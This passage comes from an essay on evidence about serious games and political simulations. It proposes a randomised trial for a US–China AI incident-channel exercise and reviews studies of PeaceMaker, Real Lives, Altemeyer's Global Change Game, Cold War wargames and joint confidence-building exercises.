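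Raymond and Usherwood mention one study of actual skills, in which Stroessner and colleagues examined Reacting to the Past, where first-year students play characters in historical debates. It found no significant benefit for writing and only a "marginal" one for speaking. Medical trainers can measure a skill directly, for example by recording how deeply someone presses on a dummy's chest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Using serious games for cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, combined 11 randomised trials and found no significant difference in depth between people trained with games and those trained in the usual way. The estimate favoured the games by 0.63, but the range of uncertainty ran from slightly worse to much better. Even in medicine, such measurements are rarer than they should be. *The Effects of Serious Games on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Training and Education*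 criticises most of the trials it reviewed for relying on questionnaires and taking place at a single centre.

Nobody has shown that political simulations build skills better than ordinary teaching does. They may well do so for negotiation, since lectures give students no practice at it, but showing this would require watching students negotiate or judging what they write.

### A plan for a small AI governance game

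The instructor teaching the US–China incident channel planned to compare forty players with forty students at a lecture, and wanted the players to correctly predict the other government's answer on at least one more clause out of ten than the lecture students did. With forty people in a session and a correlation of 0.1 between their scores, the design effect is 4.9, so each group gives about as much information as eight independent people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 clauses, about what guessing would produce, two equally good sessions would differ by a clause or more about one time in five, so a one-clause lead in this trial would be weak evidence that the game taught more.

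Ten classes of forty would give a much better test. In each class, the instructor randomly splits the students into two rooms of twenty. One room plays the game for three hours while the other spends the same time in a seminar on the two governments, working through a past incident and arguing about it. The seminar has to be good, since beating a dull lecture would show little. Its students can play the game after the last test, so nobody misses out. Because every class has both rooms, a class of unusually able students cannot bias the comparison toward the game. Friends in different rooms may still talk about the game before the last test, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

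With rooms of twenty, the design effect is 2.9, so the 200 students on each side provide as much information as about 69 independent students. The trial could detect a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.9 of a clause, which is just enough for the instructor's ambitious target. If the game worked as well as the average single-session health game, players would lead by about 0.7 of a clause. Detecting that would take about fifteen classes, which means finding colleagues at other universities or collecting results over several years.

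| When | What every student does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **A week before** | Marks ten clauses, answers five factual questions, rates their interest and negotiating skill | Starting point |
| **Two weeks after** | Marks ten new clauses and gives a percentage for how sure they are of each answer | Understanding of the other side, and confidence |
| **Same day** | Answers five new factual questions and repeats the ratings | Knowledge and interest |
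| **Same day** | Drafts one clause on a problem that came up in neither room | Skill |
| **Same day** | Answers an opinion question and makes a choice for real money | Opinion and behaviour |
| **Three months after** | Marks ten more clauses | How long the learning lasts |

The percentages show whether students are more confident than their scores justify. A student who is 85 per cent sure on average but right on six clauses out of ten is overconfident by 25 points. A game that raised scores by half a clause and confidence by 30 points might do more harm than good, particularly for students who will later negotiate. For the drafting task, specialists judge whether the other government would accept each clause, without knowing which room its author was in.

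The money test uses the payoffs from the two-country table, paid in euros. Each student is paired anonymously with someone from another class and chooses between two options labelled only A and B, which stand for testing and rushing. A student earns €1 less by choosing A than by choosing B, whatever the partner does. The organisers pay by code in sealed envelopes, so neither teachers nor classmates know who chose what. The test costs at most €1,200 for 400 students.

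Before choosing, students rate how strongly they agree that countries should accept slower progress on AI in return for joint safety testing. If players agree more strongly than the seminar students but choose A no more often, the game has probably changed what they are willing to say but not what they are willing to pay for. A student's choice over a euro is very different from a government's choice over a treaty, but it is at least made in private with money at stake.

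Students who understand the dilemma well know that B always gives them a higher payoff, so a good game might also make selfish choices more common. The instructor should decide before the trial whether that would count as a failure. If half the seminar students choose A, the trial would reliably detect a difference only if about 77 per cent of the players did, so a smaller gap would be inconclusive.

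To keep the surveys anonymous, Clark and Scherpereel matched each student's answers by asking for their maternal grandmother's first name and the street they lived on in their last year of high school. The instructor can do the same, and should give the later tests during class so that students who disliked the game answer too. The analysis should keep all players in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who left halfway through.

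An instructor with only one class can still use the clause test as a trial run. If players average five out of ten, they did no better than guessing, and the game needs changing before anyone asks nine colleagues to try it.

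## Whether play changes values and conduct

The instructor's plan tests both what students say and what they will pay for. Researchers have used both kinds of test on existing games, mostly with students and mostly within a day of play. The games were about wars, life in other countries and fighting aliens, so the results apply to AI governance only by analogy.

### Leading one side of a conflict

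PeaceMaker, a computer game from 2007, puts a single player in the role of the Israeli prime minister or the Palestinian president. As news of violence and protest arrives, the player responds with security, political or construction measures. The game scores each people's satisfaction separately. The player wins by bringing both scores to 100 and loses if either falls below 50, so a player cannot win by pleasing only their own side.

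Esra Cuhadar and Ronit Kampf tested the game on Israeli-Jewish, Israeli-Palestinian, American and Turkish students, who answered questionnaires before and after playing. In *Learning about Conflict and Negotiations through Computer Simulations* (2014), they report that all four groups learned facts about the conflict. The Americans and Turks also became better at seeing both sides' perspectives, but only on a current event, the fighting in Gaza. The Israeli and Palestinian students, who most needed to change, did not, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that games will reconcile rivals.

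*Do Computer Games Enhance Learning about Conflicts* complicates that result. Kampf and Cuhadar had Israeli-Jewish, Palestinian and Guatemalan students play another game, Global Conflicts. This time the Israelis and Palestinians who played a scenario about their own conflict changed their attitudes to it, while the Guatemalans who played one about Guatemala did not. Being a party to a conflict therefore doesn't rule out change, and the game itself seems to matter.

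In 2022 and 2023, 122 Israeli and Palestinian students played two games, PeaceMaker and Fact Finders, for half an hour each. In Fact Finders, players judge historical sources about Cyprus after the Turkish invasion of 1974. About half of each nationality played Fact Finders first. The students rated who was right on six issues, such as water and Jerusalem, on a scale from 1 (the Palestinians are absolutely right) to 5 (the Israelis are absolutely right), with 3 meaning both sides are equally right.

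| Students | First game | Before PeaceMaker | After PeaceMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Israelis** | Fact Finders | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| **Israelis** | PeaceMaker | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| **Palestinians** | Fact Finders | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| **Palestinians** | PeaceMaker | 1.72 | 1.84 |

Students who began with Cyprus moved further towards the middle. The researchers think people accept the idea of two legitimate viewpoints more easily when the example isn't their own. That is plausible, but these students had already played the Cyprus game when they gave their "before" answers, and those answers were almost the same as everyone else's. This is puzzling because when 42 other Israelis played only Fact Finders, their average moved from 3.74 to 3.29.

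The questionnaires may explain part of the effect. Students who began with Cyprus had twice rated statements such as the claim that a historical conflict has at least two perspectives, which hints at the answer the researchers wanted. The researchers doubt this explanation, because similar questions had made no difference in earlier work with PeaceMaker. They didn't assign students to the two orders at random, and they tested everyone straight after play. The last sessions took place in September 2023, a few weeks before the Hamas attack on Israel and the war in Gaza, so the scores are weak evidence of what the students believed by the end of that year.

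Moving towards 3 is also an odd definition of progress, because a student can understand why the other side claims a river and still think the claim is wrong. That understanding is more useful to negotiators than a change of opinion, and this scale doesn't measure it.

The effect of the game PeaceMaker on players' attitudes seems to depend on the role they play. In their paper *PeaceMaker*, Alhabash and Wise (2012) randomly assigned 68 American students to play either the Israeli prime minister or the Palestinian president. Before playing, the students felt more favourable towards Israelis. Those who played the Palestinian president came to like Palestinians more and Israelis less, while those who played the Israeli prime minister hardly changed. A test meant to detect attitudes that people don't state openly found no significant change in either group. In a later experiment, *Playing their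 game*, Alhabash and Wise had 172 people play for 20 minutes, and the players' stereotypes again shifted in favour of the side they had played.

Alhabash and Wise explain this through self-persuasion. In experiments from the 1950s, people who had to come up with arguments for a position came to believe it more than people who only listened to the same arguments. A player acting as the Palestinian president has to keep finding reasons for the president's actions.

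Role-play can help students understand a government they distrust, but it can also create partisans. In the US–China exercise, American students who play China may leave with more sympathy for Beijing and less for Washington, while those who play the United States may not change their views. To make players argue for both sides, the instructor could have the teams swap governments for the last round, or at least have each player write the other government's opening statement. None of these experiments tried this.

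### Living someone else's life

Real Lives is a computer game in which the player lives one person's life in another country, from birth to death. The player clicks to age the character a year at a time and makes choices about school, work, marriage or emigration. The software bases the likelihood of events such as disease or arrest on real statistics for that country. The game is mainly text, and it reports a mother's death in a single factual line.

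Bachen, Hernández-Ramos and Raphael (2012), in *Simulating REAL LIVES*, tested the effects of play in three Californian high schools. They randomly assigned 12 classrooms either to play for three lessons or to spend the same time researching a country online and preparing a presentation about it. The comparison was fair because both groups used computers and made some of their own choices. The researchers analysed 301 students, 181 of whom had played. Most players had characters from countries where the government had more power and citizens had fewer rights than in the United States.

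| | Possible range | Players | Researched a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global empathy, the next day** | 11 to 66 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| **Interest in other countries, the next day** | 4 to 24 | 19.0 | 17.2 |

On the empathy scale, students reported how connected they felt to people elsewhere, how aware they were of those people's rights, and whether they would speak up for them. After adjusting for differences at the start, players scored about 1.5 points higher than non-players. Girls outscored boys by more, 2.2 points.

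The effect on empathy is also fragile. Bachen and colleagues assigned whole classrooms to conditions but analysed students as if each had been assigned separately, a limitation they acknowledge. A rough calculation from the size of the effect suggests that it would lose statistical significance if classmates' scores had a correlation of even 0.01. The effect on interest was about three times as large on their measure, so it would be less sensitive to such a correlation.

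About three weeks later, players were still more curious about headlines and essay topics related to the countries they had studied, but not about unrelated ones. This is one of the few delayed results in this field, but it concerns only interest, and Bachen and colleagues did not measure empathy again. During the debrief, students talked about their characters in the first person, saying for example that they had died of malaria. Those who identified more with their characters also scored higher on empathy, though students who were already empathetic may find it easier to identify with a character.

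College simulations have done less well on this measure. Raymond, Jacques and Medeiros (2015) gave undergraduates in two courses an empathy questionnaire before and after several simulations, including Statecraft, and found no clear link between any of them and a change in empathy. Statecraft's players compete as countries, while players of Real Lives follow one person's misfortunes, and it may be easier to feel for a person than for a state. An AI exercise could give each delegation a short life history of someone its decisions would harm, such as a nurse in a hospital that has to disconnect its computers.

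### Cooperating after playing together

Some experimenters measure what people do after a game instead of how they feel. In *Effect of Playing Violent Video Games Cooperatively or Competitively*, Ewoldsen, Eno and colleagues (2012) had people play the shooting game Halo II as partners or opponents, then play a modified prisoner's dilemma. Those who had been partners were more likely to play tit for tat, doing whatever the other person did last time.

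Tit for tat differs from generosity because someone who plays it repays betrayal with betrayal. The result is therefore closer to Keohane's account of how self-interested states cooperate than to the hope for common ends.

In another experiment, people played a violent game either with a teammate or alone, then decided how many chips to give to a stranger who was making the same choice. A chip was worth twice as much to the recipient. If each person started with four chips, both would end with 4 points if they kept them all and 8 if they gave them all away. Someone who kept all four while the other gave everything would end with 12, which makes this a social dilemma. The people who had played with a teammate gave away more. Because the recipient was not the teammate, the effect reached at least one person outside the game, a small example of transfer.

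*Playing Video Games Cooperatively Increases Empathic Concern* reports two studies in which people who had played in a team felt more concern for others in need than people who had played alone. This happened with a violent game and, in the second study, with a neutral one. According to PsyPost's *Children who play Fortnite video game cooperatively display greater prosocial behavior afterward* (2021), children were more helpful after playing the shooting game Fortnite cooperatively. But those children knew Fortnite better than the games the others played and may have enjoyed it more, so their helpfulness may have come from being happy rather than from cooperating.

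These experiments have similar weaknesses. Participants made their choices soon after playing and with little at stake. Comparing a team with a solitary player can't separate the effect of cooperating from the effect of playing with someone else. Comparing partners with opponents is better, but on its own it doesn't show whether the partners became more cooperative or the opponents less so.

If competition does lower cooperation for a while, that matters for AI race games, whose players spend hours as rivals. The effect may not last beyond the evening, but a facilitator can reduce the risk by ending with a task that everyone does together, such as agreeing on one list of questions that the real incident channel must answer.

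### What players bring to the table

Players' values may affect how they play more than playing changes their values. Robert Altemeyer, a psychologist at the University of Manitoba, tested this with the Global Change Game, the floor-map game that students there had devised in 1991. The first person to stand up in each region became its leader and controlled its money. Leaders could buy factories, hospitals or armies, trade with each other, and secretly keep money for themselves to compete for a prize for the world's richest person. The game simulated forty years in about two and a half hours.

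Altemeyer chose the players by their scores on his scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures how readily people submit to established authorities, attack others on those authorities' behalf and insist on convention. The students didn't know they had been chosen this way. In 1998 he also used a scale of social dominance, which measures how much people want their own group to stand above others.

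| Evening | Players | War | Deaths from hunger and disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 1994, first** | 67 low in authoritarianism | None | 0.4 billion |
| **October 1994, second** | 68 high in authoritarianism | Nuclear war killed everyone. After a restart, an invasion of China killed 0.4 billion | 1.7 billion after the restart |
| **1998, first** | 53 high in authoritarianism, none high in dominance | None | 1.9 billion |
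| **1998, second** | 48 high in authoritarianism, 7 high in both | Nuclear threats, and one surrender without fighting | 1.6 billion |

On the first evening, the leaders held a summit almost immediately and later jointly paid to repair the ozone layer. The game's facilitators said they had never seen so much international cooperation. The next night, a leader doubled the price of oil, the former Soviet Union invaded North America, and the simulated world ended. *Right-Wingers Lead Simulated Global Politics Game* (Johnson, 2015), an opinion piece comparing the results with the Australian government of the day, notes that Altemeyer published the simulations in a journal in 2003.

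The nuclear war attracts the most attention but is the least reliable result. It happened on one of the three evenings with highly authoritarian players, before Altemeyer had screened anyone for dominance. In 1998, authoritarian players without any dominators started no wars and made no threats. They stayed in their own regions and told visiting foreigners to go away. When Altemeyer added seven dominators, at least four of them became leaders, and trade, bullying and an arms race followed. On all three evenings, the authoritarian players failed to cooperate on the ozone layer and lost more than a billion and a half people to hunger and disease.

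Part of that difference may come from the game's model. Its designers wanted to raise environmental awareness, and regions that refused to promote birth control suffered overcrowding and famine. Players who shared the designers' values were therefore likely to do better. Each evening also brought together people with similar views, which rarely happens in real politics.

The main weakness of Altemeyer's experiment is that its more than 230 players took part in only four runs, one for each kind of group. A single quarrelsome leader could change the course of a whole run. Altemeyer warned that the first two runs gave little basis for conclusions about the planet's future. The experiment offers some evidence about who cooperates, but a trial would need perhaps ten runs with each kind of group to separate the effect of players' values from luck.

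When a game about AI ends well, the outcome may reflect the values the players brought to it. Volunteers from a peace charity, for example, might agree to a treaty in any game. An organiser who wants to credit the game needs to know what the players valued before they played.

### Games for people with power

Supporters of serious games often point to the officials and strategists who have played them, since students rarely make decisions about treaties. RAND ran its first political-military simulations, the Cold War Games, in the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built rival versions. Players were quick to launch nuclear weapons in the mathematicians' game but showed restraint in the social scientists' game. The article attributes the difference to the realism of the second game, which engaged the players' emotions,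 and argues that the experience affected them long afterwards.

The mathematicians and the social scientists played different games, but they may also have had different attitudes to nuclear weapons beforehand. As with Altemeyer's students, some of the restraint could be due to the players rather than the game. Having the two groups exchange games would have helped to separate these effects.

In September 1961, during a tense US-Soviet dispute over Berlin, Thomas Schelling ran crisis games at Camp David for officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The organisers found it surprisingly hard to get the players to start a war. It is much less clear that the games changed what the government did. Schelling had also written a paper on nuclear strategy in Berlin that July, and it reached President Kennedy. That paper, or the danger itself, could explain later American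 caution without the games.

The political scientist Reid Pauly took a more systematic approach in a 2018 article in *International Security*, examining declassified records of 26 political-military wargames. In these games, American officials and experts were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. This is good evidence of how such people behave in games, and it agrees with how governments have behaved since 1945. But the records can't show that playing made anyone more restrained, since nobody measured the players' views before and after. Like Altemeyer's evenings, they may mainly reflect attitudes the players already had.

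Proud Prophet, a secret American game in June 1983, is the favourite example of a game that changed policy. Players acted out a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc in which limited nuclear strikes failed to stop the fighting. The simulated war ended in a full nuclear exchange that killed about half a billion people. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strategist Paul Bracken writes that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part, and that the result led the Reagan administration to drop ideas about limited nuclear war and soften its language.

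That may be true, and it is the strongest case of its kind because people at the top took part. The timing also fits, since Reagan gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. But other influences could also explain the change. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and an election was approaching. In October 1983 he also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. A memo from the autumn of 1983 that cited the game as the reason for dropping a plan would be much better evidence than a later account of the mood in the administration.

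The claim about the hotline between Washington and Moscow is easier to check because the dates are known. RAND Europe traces the idea to a RAND game in 1961. By then, Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had already urged a direct line on both candidates in the 1960 presidential election, and Gerard Smith, a State Department official, had also suggested one. Schelling gave some of the credit to *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel about an unauthorised nuclear attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed the hotline agreement the following June.

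People were already promoting the idea before the 1961 game, so it can't have originated there. Playing the game may have usefully persuaded some of the officials, but the missile crisis explains the timing better. These cases don't prove that games have no effect on policy, because people rarely keep the records that would settle the question. A modern organiser could ask officials to write down their preferred policy before and after an exercise, then compare both answers with what their departments did over the following year.

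### Rivals at one table

If officials learn from playing the role of a rival state, they might learn more from playing alongside that state's officials. One proposal is for states competing over AI to hold joint exercises as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes each side's conduct easier for the other to interpret without limiting its weapons. According to press reports, the measures from the 2026 Trump–Xi summits did not include a joint exercise.

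Rival governments have held joint exercises before, usually against a danger neither had created. During the 2010s, American and Chinese soldiers met regularly to rehearse disaster relief, partly in tabletop exercises. In 2006 the United States and Russia founded a partnership against nuclear terrorism, and it ran exercises too. A runaway AI agent of the kind in RAND's Robot Insurgency would fit this pattern, since it threatens both sides.

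These precedents also show how little such contact can prevent. Russia annexed Crimea eight years after the partnership began. Beijing cancelled several military talks with Washington in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Governments can cancel joint exercises just as easily, so the exercises are most likely to stop when the two sides most need them. That is a good reason to use them to settle procedures, which remain useful after the meetings stop.

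The incident channel shows how this could work. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network, and Washington calls to say it was an accident and promises the agent's logs within six hours. Before the call, Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It also thinks a government that had attacked would have a 30 per cent chance of producing convincing false logs by the deadline. Beijing's conclusion should depend on how often an honest government would meet that deadline.

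| How often an honest government delivers in time | Chance of an accident if the logs arrive | Chance of an accident if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 75% | 13% |
| **50%** | 63% | 42% |

Engineers and lawyers may need more than six hours to find the logs and clear them for release. If honest governments release them within six hours only half the time, but Beijing assumes they do so 90 per cent of the time, it will treat a bureaucratic delay as near proof of an attack. A joint drill would give both sides a realistic figure, or persuade them to prepare the logs in advance, even if they don't like or trust each other.

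The drill would also teach a dishonest government what evidence the other side finds convincing. If an honest government supplied its logs promptly 90 per cent of the time, and practice raised an attacker's success at faking them from 30 to 60 per cent, receiving logs would mean only a 60 per cent chance of an accident. The two sides therefore need evidence that is hard to fake, such as records that a neutral body has stored from the start. Officials in a joint game may also hold back and recite their government's public position, because showing how Beijing would really react would give the other side useful information.

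Private experts and retired officials are sensible first players because they can speak more freely, though they can only report what they learned to decision-makers. The PeaceMaker and Fact Finders results tentatively suggest starting with somebody else's dispute. American and Chinese players could first handle an AI accident between two invented countries, with each delegation split between the two sides, and turn to the channel between their own countries in the afternoon.

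### From a game to an agreement

The larger hope is that games can help bring about cooperative AI governance by changing the people who play them. For that to happen, players must change, the change must last and carry over to their work, the players must have influence, and their institutions must respond. There is less evidence for the later steps.

| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
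| **Players change** | Experiments with random assignment found small changes in empathy, and sympathy for the side a person played | Moderate, and the change can favour one side |
| **The change lasts** | Real Lives players were still more interested in other countries about three weeks later | Weak for interest, weaker for values |
| **It transfers** | People gave more to a stranger soon after playing in a team | Weak, with nothing comparable for conduct at work |
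| **The right people play** | Officials, congressional staff and researchers at AI companies attend AI exercises | Strong on attendance, though they usually play without their foreign counterparts |
| **Institutions respond** | Accounts of Proud Prophet and the hotline | Anecdotal |

Surveys of World Climate players also found modest gains in intent, the first step toward changed conduct. The study of members of Congress who used En-ROADS could give better evidence on transfer and influence.

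Even under generous assumptions, few players end up acting differently at work. As an invented example, suppose 24 people play, half of them change, the change lasts for half of those, and a quarter of the remainder act on it at work. That leaves one or two people. If one participant in ten has any influence over AI policy, organisers would need about seven sessions to produce one influential person who behaves differently. If half have influence, they would need between one and two. Organisers control the choice of players more directly than any other step, and it makes a large difference to the result.

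Powerful players, however, may change less than students do, because they have firm views and instructions from their governments. An official who does change may later move to another post, and the successor will not have played. Changing officials' personal values is therefore a slow and uncertain way to influence a government.

A game can also affect policy more directly, without changing players' values, by exposing gaps that officials can fix. If an exercise reveals that nobody knows who would answer the incident line at night, an official can put a name in the rota the next day. Once the fix is in the procedures, nobody has to remember the lesson. The hotline story would be an example if it were true. The evidence for this kind of effect is also mostly anecdotal, but it is much easier to collect, because an organiser can list the gaps an exercise exposed and check six months later how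 many have been closed.
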